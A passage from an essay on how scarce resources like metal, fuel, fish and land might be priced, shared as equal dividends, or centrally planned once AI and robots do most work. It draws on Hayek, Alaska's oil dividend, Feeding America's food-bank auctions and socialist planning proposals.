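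Once AI can transfer the knowledge to headquarters, whether central ownership is better depends on how much the cafés gain from working together. It is sure to be better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction raises the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of the return before that increase that the manager could get alone. If managers could get 20% alone, central ownership is sure to be better when joint direction raises the return by more than 60%.

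In his published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that this could happen but thinks the opposite could too. A chain's most valuable know-how, in marketing and supply, is often at headquarters, and AI could make it available to individual café owners. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies. That seems right, since the model is about who should own a café and its ovens. A company that runs ten thousand cafés from one office also still buys its coffee at a market price.

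Full automation probably removes much of Hayek's knowledge problem in production. A robot at a mine can report an idle drill or a richer vein of ore as soon as it finds one. The economist Daron Acemoglu disagrees, arguing in a 2023 column, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with the knowledge Hayek meant. His argument is more convincing about people's wants than about production, because people often find out how much they want something only when they have to give up something else for it.

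People also have reasons to exaggerate how much a resource is worth to them. If a clinic can get free metal by declaring that its scanner is worth 50, it will declare 50, and so will other clinics. If the clinic has to pay for metal out of a fixed budget, an inflated claim leaves it less money for other things. An AI with complete data on every mine in the world could still have this problem with the clinics.

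Automation might also make market prices less informative. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers AI agents that shop for people and sometimes buy the wrong things. In a large market, these errors do little harm if they are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or if a third party manipulates them, prices may stop reflecting what people want. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) finds that, as trading algorithms improve, prices in financial markets can reflect newly discovered facts less well but become more informative for people who can't study public data closely. A planner who copied market prices would copy their faults too.

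### Where economists expect scarcity to move

Economists who take full automation seriously mostly expect scarcity to shift to other things. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies the economics of AI, objects to the term "post-scarcity" and prefers "material abundance." He says economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, and resources will still have prices even if AI goes very well. Someone in 1800 who heard that people would one day be 20 times richer would have thought this meant the end of scarcity, but people today still have to compare their incomes with prices.

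His definition is slightly too broad, since it would also cover Menger's Carpathian timber, which had a price only because landholders controlled access to it. But Korinek's objection holds for anything that would run short if it were free.

Korinek argues that the economy's bottleneck was land for most of history and human labour after the Industrial Revolution, which is why wages rose. If AI makes labour easy to reproduce, the next bottleneck might be energy or certain rare earths, and in the very long run simply energy and matter. He doesn't think any of these is the obvious candidate, but he expects whatever becomes the bottleneck to be the most valuable thing in the economy.

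In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their income in what he calls the relational sector, where the human who provides a service is part of its value. Its workers include teachers, nurses, therapists and live performers. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over three-quarters of past shifts in spending between sectors, such as the shift from food to services. He thinks that as people get richer, they will increasingly want things that other people can't have.

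His evidence for that last claim comes from experiments. In one, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In another, exclusivity raised the value of human-made artworks by 44% but of AI-generated ones by only 21%, apparently because buyers felt that a machine could always make more.

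These findings matter for natural resources too, although Imas doesn't apply them that way. A wild cod or a house on a particular headland can't be reproduced either, so people may want it more as everything else becomes easy to get. That would undercut the premise that wants level off. But the experiments involved small purchases by people in today's economy, so they don't show how strong the effect would be for people who already had nearly everything.

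Philip Trammell replied to Imas that history suggests the opposite. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is close to zero. He thinks this is because people kept inventing other things to buy. If he is right, an automated economy will keep producing new goods that require materials, and demand for metals will have no obvious ceiling.

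Neither side of this exchange expects natural resources to become free. Imas says in a footnote that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a great deal of income. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), which models cheap automated goods alongside a resource in fixed supply, likewise rejects the inference that cheap goods make money irrelevant.

### Who pays, and to whom

Koopmans called his theory "pre-institutional" because it starts from technology and human needs and leaves open who owns what. He noted that perfect competition and perfect planning would both allocate resources efficiently, and that neither exists. The metal in the example would have a price of 3 under either system, so the fact that it has a price is not an argument for a market.

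It doesn't follow that anyone must pay the 3, either. The community could send 60 units to the scanner factory and 40 to the vehicle factory without charging for them. It could also own the metal jointly, sell it at 3 a unit and divide the 300 among its members. A private owner could sell it at the same price and keep the 300, which is most of the 420 that the whole plan is worth. The factories would make the same things in all three cases, but people's incomes would differ greatly.

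A price helps decide who gets 40 vehicles when 80 people want one. Suppose half of them value a vehicle at 5 and the other half at 1. At a price of 3, if everyone can afford it, the first group buys all 40 vehicles, for a total value of 200. A lottery would on average give half the vehicles to each group, for a total value of 120. The advantage of a price over a lottery therefore grows as people differ more in how much they value something, and it disappears when they all value it equally.

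Prices also leave some things out. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which compares ways of running a simulated economy, notes that prices don't automatically account for rights, distribution, public goods or environmental costs. Mises acknowledged part of this in 1920. He wrote that someone calculating the profit from a waterworks could not include the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil, except through the loss of tourists. He thought people could weigh such things directly, alongside the money.

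Distribution is the most serious omission once wages have ended. In the metal example the members voted on what a scanner was worth, but in a market its worth depends on what people can pay. Suppose that patients have lost their wages and their hospitals can offer only 2 for a scanner, while people who own robot factories still offer 3 for a vehicle. The vehicles now get metal first, and all 80 of them use 80 units. The remaining 20 units make 10 scanners, and the price of metal falls from 3 to 1. The market has cleared and no metal is idle, but there are 20 fewer scanners for patients who need them as much as before.

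Machines could outbid people in the same way. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model in which AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself. In every stable outcome, the AI produces only copies, and human consumption falls to zero. Metal in that economy could have a market-clearing price even if none of it went to people.

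## The case for equal shares in scarce resources

Patients who have lost their wages may badly need scanners, but they cannot outbid the owners of robot factories for the metal. One remedy is to keep charging a price for metal but change who can pay it, by giving everyone an equal claim to the metal. Supporters start by observing that nobody made the oil, the ore or the fish.

Thomas Paine argued this way about land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). In its natural state, he wrote, the earth was the common property of the human race. A farmer who improved a field owned the improvement but owed everyone else a ground rent for the land itself. Paine wanted to collect the rent through a tax on inheritances and use it to pay everyone £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50.

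The price of cod can be divided in the same way. The owner of the robot boat has a claim to the 50 pence it costs to land a kilogram, and everyone has an equal claim to the £9.50 of scarcity rent. Automation strengthens the case for equal shares, because human effort explains less and less of the price. But if nobody made the fish, that might also mean nobody owns them and anyone may take them, which is open access. The case for equal shares therefore also needs the premise that nobody has a better claim than anyone else. People who live beside an oil field, or whose families have fished a bay for generations, often dispute that premise.

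### A thousand credits a week

In *Manna*, the American writer Marshall Brain imagined a society run on equal shares. A corporation sells a billion shares at $1,000 each, buys land, mines and factories, and ends up with all of Australia. Robots do the work and recycle everything. Two recruiters tell Jacob, an unemployed American, that everything is free, and he asks what would stop him from demanding a gigantic house on a thousand acres. They explain that each citizen gets 1,000 credits a week. An outfit costs 6 credits, and most housing costs between 100 and 500 a week.

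So the goods are free only in the sense that nobody has to earn the credits. Australia has about 2 billion acres, or two for each of the billion shareholders, and Jacob's estate would use up the land of 500 people. Nobody could set the charges in credits without shadow prices for land, energy and metal, so Brain's Australia has prices and citizens pay them, even though the recruiters say the credits only keep track of the resources each person uses.

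The recruiters add that many people don't spend their thousand credits. If that were true of everyone, most of the catalogue would be close to free, and the credits would matter only for a few things, such as thousand-acre estates. Brain also relies on perfect recycling to keep the common pool from shrinking. Recycling might nearly work for aluminium, but a weekly allowance of oil would have to fall over time.

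In Jacobin's *Four Futures* (2011), the American sociologist Peter Frase assumes that machines have taken over all the work and describes four possible futures, which differ in whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether people are equal or ranked in a hierarchy. In the essay's Spanish version, *Cuatro futuros para armar* (2019), he calls equality with abundance communism and equality with scarcity socialism. Hierarchy with abundance is "rentism", in which the owners of designs charge for goods that cost almost nothing to copy, and hierarchy with scarcity is "exterminism".

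Under Frase's socialism, people would still have to limit what they consume. A Workers' Liberty review (2017) of his later book says that markets would probably be the best way to do this if incomes were fairly equal, and that planning the scarce resources would also take much ingenuity. So even a socialist scenario that begins with full automation keeps prices for whatever is scarce.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained in 1981 why equal budgets should be combined with prices. He imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. When the auction ends, nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, because they could have bid for it themselves. Giving everyone an identical bundle would also leave nobody preferring someone else's, but many people would get things they didn't want.

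### Ten people and a hundred litres

A ration that people may sell works the same way as a price combined with a dividend. Suppose ten people share 100 litres of fuel a month. Five are light users, who each want 9 − p litres at a price of p points, and five are heavy users, who each want 21 − p. Total demand is 150 − 10p, which equals 100 litres at a price of 5 points.

If everyone receives 10 litres and may trade, each light user keeps 4 litres and sells 6 for 30 points. Each heavy user buys 6 litres for 30 points and uses 16.

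Suppose that a common fund sells all the fuel at 5 points a litre and pays the proceeds back equally. It takes in 500 points, so everyone gets a dividend of 50. A light user buys 4 litres for 20 points and has 30 left. A heavy user buys 16 litres for 80 points, which is 30 more than the dividend.

The two schemes produce the same result for any pattern of demand. Someone with m points who uses x litres has m − 5(x − 10) points left under the tradable ration and m + 50 − 5x left under the sale with a dividend, which is the same amount. Since everyone faces the same choices under both schemes, the same price clears the market.

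| | Tradable ration | Sale at 5, dividend of 50 | Ration without resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres used by each light user | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Points gained by each light user | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Litres used by each heavy user | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Points paid by each heavy user, net | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Litres nobody uses | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The dividend has to be an equal share of the actual proceeds. If fuel becomes scarcer and its price doubles to 10 points a litre, the proceeds from ten litres rise to 100 points, which still buys ten litres. A fixed payment of 50 points would buy only five.

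If resale is banned, light users burn only 9 litres each and waste the tenth, because saving fuel no longer earns them anything. Heavy users have to stop at 10, although each would pay up to 11 points for a little more. Lifting the ban would help both groups. A light user would give up driving worth 12.5 points and receive 30, while a heavy user would pay 30 for fuel worth 48. The total gain for all ten people would be 177.5 points a month.

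The ban removes the market price, but people still value fuel differently, so they have a reason to trade. In Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, the citizens of the Culture can have almost anything they like, but a famous composer's concert has a limited number of seats. To get tickets, they invite people they can't stand to dinner, agree to go camping with them and even agree to pregnancies. They offer their company and their bodies because machines have made everything else too common to be worth trading. The novel is fiction, but Radford's fellow prisoners also traded their rations.

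### Fuel quotas, computing and oil dividends

The British writer David Fleming designed a tradable ration for a whole country. The University of Bristol's *Tradable Energy Quotas* dates the proposal to 1996 and says it attracted cautious interest from both main British parties. Under the rules in *Lean Energy* (Fleming, 2005), every adult would get the same number of units free, while companies and the government would have to bid for theirs at a weekly tender. Buying petrol or electricity would use up units automatically. People who used less than their share could sell the rest, and the total would shrink every week according to a budget set 20 years ahead.

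Fleming's supporters contrasted this with leaving fuel to the market. Dark Optimism's *TEQs (downstream) or Cap and Dividend (upstream)?* (2008) objects to "rationing by price", in which the poor have to do without. That objection is fair if the sellers keep the proceeds, but it is much weaker against a cap with an equal dividend, since the ten fuel users had identical choices under both schemes.

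The practical differences are in cost and psychology. Dark Optimism's later *Fee and Dividend or TEQs?* (2015) concedes that charging energy suppliers is cheaper than giving everyone an account, but argues that personal quotas would involve people in changing how they live. Britain's environment department estimated in 2008 that a personal carbon-trading scheme would cost £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run. Automation would presumably cut that cost, and the choice would then depend on the psychological argument, but no country has tried personal carbon quotas on a national scale.

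Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted to tax companies and land and distribute the proceeds, as he wrote in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). TechSpot reported that in 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a slice of a future AI model's computing capacity and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He told the podcaster Theo Von that everybody might get a trillion tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*.

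Computing capacity is mostly reproducible, but building and running it takes metal and energy. The right to resell a share matters more for computing than for fuel. Even a trillion tokens would help someone get cod only if the seller accepted them. If most sellers did, tokens would be a currency, much like Musk's kilowatt-hours. They would also be a poor way to save, because better chips would keep making each token cheaper to produce.

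By 2026 Altman was talking about shares in companies as well. OpenAI offered the US government 5% of its stock, worth $42.6 billion, according to a Euronews report carried by Gooya News (2026). Divided among some 340 million Americans, that stake would be worth about $125 per person. The report also says the idea of a public wealth fund that pays citizens came from Alaska's oil dividend.

Alaska is the best-known place where residents receive cash for an equal claim to a natural resource. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. The legislature cannot spend the principal, but since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings. Its first plan gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court rejected that,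 so every eligible resident, child or adult, gets the same amount. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The fund partly solves the problem that oil can be used only once. It turns some of the oil wealth into investments that can last, so Alaskans born after the wells run dry can still have a share. But the dividend is no longer equivalent to a fuel ration, because Alaskans buy petrol at the market price while their dividend depends on the fund's investments and the state's politics. If the price of petrol doubles, the dividend does not automatically double.

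Economists have mostly studied whether Alaska's dividend discourages work. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found that the share of people with jobs did not fall and that part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Under full automation, discouraging work would not be a concern, so the size of the payment matters more. The world produces nearly five barrels of oil per person a year. If the scarcity rent were $40 a barrel, an equal share would come to a little under $200 a year, far too little to replace a wage.

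### Bidding for potatoes and pasta

The most detailed evidence on using points to allocate scarce goods comes from Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. In 2005 it stopped deciding which food each food bank would get and let them bid for it with an artificial currency. The economist Canice Prendergast helped design the system and described it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

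Under the old system, a food bank's place in the queue depended on how much food it had received relative to a measure of local poverty called the Goal Factor. The food bank at the top had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refused load still counted as food received. The queue distributed pounds of food almost exactly in proportion to need, with a food bank that had 1% more need receiving 1.01% more pounds.

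Feeding America counted a pound of crisps the same as a pound of peanut butter, and it didn't know what the food banks already had, since they got about three-quarters of their food elsewhere. It offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank that had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast recalls that John Arnold, a food bank director on the committee redesigning the allocation system, still opposed markets. Arnold told him that he was a socialist and that this was why he ran a food bank.

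The new currency is called shares, and food banks can't exchange it for dollars. They make sealed bids at noon and 4 p.m. from Monday to Friday, and the highest bidder for each truckload pays what it bid. Prendergast preferred to charge the winner the second-highest bid, which gives bidders less reason to be strategic, but the committee thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer. Food banks can also bid negative amounts, down to −2,000 shares, to earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

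At midnight, Feeding America returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks in proportion to need. If they spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200, whether or not it bought anything. This works like the fuel fund's dividend, except that each food bank's portion depends on its need. The charity also increases the number of shares when the supply of food grows, to keep prices roughly stable. The system was still running in late 2025, when Marketplace (2025) reported on its twice-daily auctions.

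Between 2005 and 2011, a food bank could get 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. The price of produce was so low because food banks already had plenty from local donors, so more was worth almost nothing to them. Scarce goods in an automated economy might have similarly extreme prices if people already had most other things for free.

Food banks with poor local supplies tended to buy the cheaper foods. They received 66% more of these and 10% more of the expensive foods than under the queue, partly because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. In a later study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimated that reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, and Arnold became one of the system's most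 enthusiastic users.

Another economist, Sam Altmann (not OpenAI's Sam Altman), used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the queue. His paper, *Choice by Design*, found that the auctions were worth as much to the food banks as 32.7% more food, and that on average 87.9% of them were better off. He attributed 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% to offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. Holding goods back for a few hours and allocating them together might therefore achieve much of the benefit people credit to prices. Both economists' estimates rely on models of what food banks want, because neither could see what the food banks had in stock.

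Shares act as a unit of account and a means of payment, and food banks can save them, so they perform all the functions of money within the food bank system. An earlier version of Prendergast's study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016), argues that pricing a small part of the food can correct imbalances in the rest. That is encouraging for a society that wants to keep most goods free and price only the scarce ones.

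Prendergast doubts that the scheme would work everywhere. Food arrives constantly, over a million pounds of it a day, so a food bank that loses an auction can soon try again. The food banks also expect to be bidding for many years. Oil and copper arrive steadily too, but someone who wants to live on a particular headland may get only one chance in a lifetime.

### Unequal needs and unequal wealth

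Equal shares can be unfair to people with different needs. If one of the heavy fuel users needs 16 litres to power medical equipment, that person still pays 30 points a month that a healthy neighbour keeps, even with an equal dividend. Feeding America tries to avoid this by giving poorer areas bigger budgets and letting smaller food banks borrow shares, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025).

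However, measuring need is harder than counting people. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) points out that the charity's formula doesn't account for differences in local donors' generosity. It suggests letting food banks also bid on broad, pre-packed assortments. If food banks with few donations care less about which foods they get, they would choose the assortments, and the system could direct more help to them without inspecting warehouses. A food bank also bids on behalf of thousands of people, and *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* (2024) notes that a single bid can cover very different preferences. Individual budgets would solve that problem, but an official would then have to judge each person's needs, and people would have reasons to exaggerate them.

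Unequal wealth causes a different problem. Suppose the ten people all like fuel equally and spend a tenth of everything they have on it. Five of them have 50 points each from other sources, and the other five have 850 each. With 100 litres on sale and an equal dividend, the price is again 5 and the dividend is again 50. Each poor person now has 100 points and buys 2 litres, while each rich person has 900 and buys 18. The dividend has doubled what the poor can spend, but the rich still use nine times as much fuel.

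If an outside owner kept the proceeds, the price would be 4.50 and each poor person would get only 1.1 litres. A ration without resale would give everyone 10 litres, but the poor would sell most of that if they could, because they would rather have 2 litres and 90 points than 10 litres and 50 points. Banning resale gives them more fuel but makes them worse off by their own judgement. Martin Weitzman showed that whether prices or rations are better at getting a good to those who need it most depends on whether people differ more in their needs or in their incomes.

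Feeding America avoids the problem by keeping dollars out of its system, because it feared that food would go to the best fund-raisers if food banks paid in real money. Brain's Australia avoids it by abolishing private property. Separate points would need similar protection in a society where some people owned robot factories and others owned nothing, since a factory owner could offer a neighbour almost anything for their fuel outside the points system.

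### Saving, selling and setting the total

Equal budgets can also become unequal over time. Suppose the ten people receive 500 points a month between them, which can buy only fuel. If they spend everything, fuel costs 5 points a litre. If they save half their points for a year, the price falls to 2.50 and they accumulate 3,000 points. If they all spend their savings in the thirteenth month, 3,500 points will go towards 100 litres and the price will jump to 35. Anyone who had not saved could then buy very little.

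Points that expire prevent this but encourage people to use up fuel at the end of the month. Feeding America instead stops issuing shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000. It lends shares to smaller food banks without interest, and they repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night. From 2008 to 2011, about 11% of winning bids used this credit.

Letting people sell all their future shares at once is riskier. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen the same voucher, with a face value of 10,000 roubles, for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to company managers and investment funds. Alaska's dividend has lasted longer partly because residents receive it each year and lose it when they leave, so investors have no permanent claims to buy.

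The dividend is less secure politically. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of its funding, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the payment annually, like other spending. Because the government can halve the dividend in a bad year, residents' equal claim to it is weaker than ownership.

It is also unclear who should get a share. Fleming would have given units only to adults, whereas Alaska pays children too. If the argument for equal shares is that nobody made the oil, there is no obvious reason to limit them to Alaskans. Alaska's 2022 dividends totaled about $2 billion, or about 25 cents for each person on Earth.

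Somebody also has to decide how much to take in total. At a price of 5 points, the ten fuel users would gain from voting themselves an extra litre this month, and the harm would fall on later users, who have no vote. Likewise, too large a catch of fish does the same damage to the stock however fairly people divide it. Fleming wanted an independent committee to set the total, so that neither voters nor ministers could raise it when fuel was short. The committee would have had to choose a figure for every week of the next 20 years, and it could not have used the principle of equal shares to do so.

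## The case for allocation by planners and governments

Fleming's committee would set the total amount of fuel and let people trade it. Governments can go further and decide who gets a resource and what they may do with it. The first argument for this is that markets respond only to wants backed by money. In *Toward a Definition of Economic Justice*, the American economist Lester Thurow (1973) wrote that somebody without income or wealth may have needs and desires, "but he has no economic demands". If machines end wages and a few people own the machines, most of the population could be in this position.

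### Goods that people should not have to bid for

*On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, by the economist James Tobin (1970), gave the name "specific egalitarianism" to the view that society should share out certain goods more equally than income. His examples included votes, military service, wartime food and basic medical care. People who don't mind that the rich have better cars may still object if the rich can buy their way out of the army. According to Dimand (2003), the paper also combined equal distribution of essentials with cash payments to the poor, which would leave relative prices to the market.

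Economists usually reply that cash alone would be enough. This is largely true for reproducible goods, because robots will make more chairs if poor people can afford them. But when the supply is fixed, poor people can get more only if others get less. Among the ten fuel users with unequal wealth, the rich still bought nine times as much as the poor after everyone received an equal dividend.

In the metal example, the best plan was 30 scanners and 40 vehicles, but the market produced 10 scanners and 80 vehicles when patients lost their wages. A government could restore the best plan by reserving 60 units of metal for hospitals and selling the other 40. But it would have to know how many scanners patients needed. If they needed only 20, ten would stand idle and the community would have given up 20 vehicles to make them. A subsidy that let hospitals offer more than 6 for each scanner they needed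 would also work, and would give hospitals less reason to order scanners they didn't need.

*Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987), which compares how different groups fare under each system, points out that the usual argument for rations and queues assumes that governments can't subsidize the poor directly. But a government that can run a national ration can probably also send out payments, so the practical argument is weaker than it looks. Tobin's moral argument still holds, especially when one person decides what to buy or sell and another needs the good. For example, a parent may sell the family's medicine ration and consider themselves better off, even if their child is not.

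### Future people, pollution and war

People who haven't been born yet can't bid for oil. Today's owners may leave some in the ground for future generations if they expect its price to rise, but they will compare this with selling it now and investing the money. At 5% interest, a barrel that would bring a profit of $40 today has to bring a profit of about $5,260 in a century to be worth keeping. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), Cockshott and Cottrell, a computer scientist and an economist who favour socialist planning, give the example of a proposed tidal barrage across the Severn. Critics complained that, at the British government's discount rate, almost free electricity thirty years later counted for practically nothing.

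A planner could give future people more weight, but nothing forces planners to. Cockshott and Cottrell admit that socialist Eastern Europe had a dismal environmental record, which they blame partly on a lack of democracy. Future people can't vote, so democracy solves only part of the problem.

Pollution is a simpler case. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $40 to supply and is worth $60 to the buyer, but burning it does $30 of damage to other people. The buyer and seller together gain $20 from the sale, which is less than the damage. A tax of $30 would stop the sale without any official choosing who gets fuel. If the damage becomes catastrophic once total use passes a certain level, a fixed limit is safer than a tax, because nobody knows exactly how much people will burn at a given price. But a government can set such a limit and still let people trade within it.

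National security gives officials a stronger reason to decide who gets a resource. The highest bidder for a metal may be a hostile state, and a factory that relies on the cheapest foreign supplier may have no supplier in a war. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board divided steel, copper and aluminium among the armed forces and other government agencies, which passed their allotments on to contractors. The board could do this because it controlled a few basic materials and most people agreed on the main aim. Peacetime planners would have to serve many more aims.

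### Neurath's plans without a common unit

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought peacetime planners could learn from war economies. He had studied how governments at war count grain, trains and shells instead of profits, and in 1919 he ran a planning office in revolutionary Munich. He wanted planners to do all their accounting in physical units.

Neurath's planners would need statistics on stocks, machines and the inputs each process uses. They would use these to draw up several complete plans and describe how people would live under each, including housing, food, health and hours of work. People or their representatives would then choose a plan. If a plan needed more copper than existed, the planners would have to cut something and redo it.

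With 100 units of metal, for example, voters could choose among 30 scanners and 40 vehicles, 10 scanners and 80 vehicles, or 30 scanners and no vehicles, with 40 units left in the ground. Nobody would have to say what a scanner was worth, but the choice would imply relative values. If voters preferred 30 scanners and 40 vehicles to 29 scanners and 42 vehicles, they would show that they valued one more scanner at least as much as two more vehicles.

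Neurath used coal to argue for keeping such choices open. In 1928 he argued that the decision whether to save coal by making people work harder depends partly on whether water and solar power will improve. If they don't, burning too much coal now could leave later generations to freeze. People can't settle that question with any unit of account, because the answer depends on a forecast and on how much they care about their descendants.

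His method becomes unmanageable when there are too many products for voters to compare plans. Cockshott and Cottrell concede that Mises and Hayek were probably right about the 1919 proposals. In 1993 they suggested that neural networks might eventually optimize a whole economy without a common unit, much as a butterfly's nervous system balances the effort of flying against the nectar it may find. However, developers generally train today's neural networks by reducing a single number, the training loss, and anyone choosing that number for an economy would have to decide how many vehicles one scanner was worth.

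### Lange's trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that planners should set prices for raw materials and machines instead of leaving them to a market. A planning board would start with any set of accounting prices. Factory managers would take these as given, choose the cheapest mix of inputs and expand production until making one more unit cost as much as the unit's price. Households would spend their incomes in ordinary shops. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over.

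Suppose 100 tonnes of copper are available and factories together want 180 − 20p tonnes at an accounting price of p. The board starts at a price of 2, so factories ask for 140 tonnes and the shortage is 40. If the board raises the price by one point for every 40 tonnes of shortage, the next price is 3 and the shortage falls to 20 tonnes. It is 10 tonnes at 3.5 and 5 tonnes at 3.75, and the price approaches 4, where factories want exactly 100. The supply of copper stays the same throughout, and the shortage shrinks because factories give up the uses that are worth less to them than the price.

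The board needs to know only the size of each shortage or surplus. Managers need to know their own production methods, and people reveal what they want by what they buy. But the board can easily overreact. Suppose it changes the price by one point for every 10 tonnes of shortage or surplus. A shortage of 40 tonnes then pushes the price from 2 to 6. At that price factories want only 60 tonnes, which leaves a surplus of 40, so the board cuts the price back to 2. The shortage returns, and the price keeps swinging between 2 and 6 indefinitely.

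Computers could run these steps before anyone delivered any copper. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a slow, pre-electronic computing device whose price swings make some people richer and others poorer.

In his essay, Lange accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer, and he wanted to keep shops for consumer goods. He thought computers mattered most for long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions and a big investment changes those conditions. Planners would need to calculate future shadow prices instead. To do so, they would first have to choose a goal, such as the fastest growth in national income, and the shadow prices of oil and copper would depend on that choice.

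### Ten million products

Cockshott and Cottrell criticized Lange for leaving the balance between industries to trial and error in the real economy. They wanted to calculate it in advance, using hours of labour as the unit of account. Every enterprise would report how much labour and how much of each input it used per unit of output. The planners would calculate a product's total labour by adding the labour in its inputs to the labour spent directly on making it. This is the same kind of equation as the one for the machine made from ore, with labour in place of ore, but the planners would solve it for every product at once. They could use the same data to calculate how much steel, power and other inputs a chosen list of final goods would require.

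Nove estimated that the Soviet economy had about 10 million distinct products. Solving the planning equations for all of them by the standard method would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. Repeated approximation would have cut this to about three years. But most products have few direct inputs, perhaps 100 each, so a computer can skip the inputs a product doesn't use. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated that this shortcut would reduce the time to about 17 minutes. The fastest supercomputers today are billions of times faster. The first Soviet model of this kind, built in 1960, distinguished only 157 products.

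The 17-minute calculation produces a consistent plan for a given list of goods. Planners would still have to decide which goods to put on the list and whether to build a railway through a hill or around it. To find the best plan, they would have to compare methods and stay within every resource limit, as Kantorovich did.

Cockshott and Cottrell would use the prices of consumer goods to correct planning mistakes. Workers would receive certificates for their hours and spend them in shops, which would cancel each certificate so that nobody could lend or invest it. Suppose a coat takes 2 hours to make, but shops have to charge 2.6 hours to avoid running out. Because the price is 30% above the labour cost, the planners would make more coats, and they would keep adjusting output until the two figures matched.

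This rule fails for wild cod. If cod takes one hour of labour to catch and sells for the equivalent of five, planners following the rule would increase the catch, even though the fish may already be close to collapse. Cockshott and Cottrell accept that labour accounts don't deal fully with natural resources. They suggest that industries using up a resource should pay for research into substitutes, and that democratic debate should sometimes override the accounts. That may help with oil, but research can't determine what shops should charge for this year's cod.

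Under full automation, the labour accounts would be empty and nobody would earn certificates. Planners could issue equal certificates and count energy instead of labour. Cockshott and Cottrell mention that, mathematically, any commodity used in making everything else might do as well as labour. But energy accounts would leave out copper, as labour accounts do. The planners would need a shadow price for copper as well, and their accounts would then look much like a market's.

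### What AI changes

Computing a plan is the part of planning that more intelligence helps with most. AI can find better production methods as well as solve the equations. It can also help a central office handle more of the facts, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show by adding limited attention to their model of a company. With N local managers and a head office that can keep track of only K of them, central ownership is sure to be better if

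λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, and a manager acting alone could get 20% of the return on their effort. If head office can follow only 50 of the cafés, joint direction has to raise the return by 141% before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets head office follow all 100, a rise of just over 20% is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this kind of centralization has already begun. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops by satellite, and managers at headquarters decided what each shop would stock. Walmart's example counts against *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, which argues that AI can't make central planning viable even inside firms. But Walmart still bought and sold at market prices.

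Simulations haven't settled the matter. One of the 2026 experiments, reported in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, gave a planner and a market the same 150 industries. On a score for unmet needs and other failures, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31. However, the planner had data on which inputs each industry needed, the market's firms didn't use that data, and about 41% of industries in a typical run had no firm at all. The paper says these choices favour the planner. The result is weak evidence about real economies, but it does show that such a planner can run quickly and cope with some errors in its data.

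Many critics reply that the important knowledge will never reach a central computer. Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote in July 2026 that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and belongs to the people who acquired it through their work (quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek by DBx, 2026). This is a good objection to planning today's economy, but it becomes much weaker once robots do the work.

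The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the better objection that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway, despite opposition from the rest of the company, and people discovered that they wanted one. A planner could imitate this by setting aside some metal for projects that the main plan rejects. This doesn't require private ownership, but someone has to be free to use resources in ways the planner considers wasteful.

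### Free meals and free electricity

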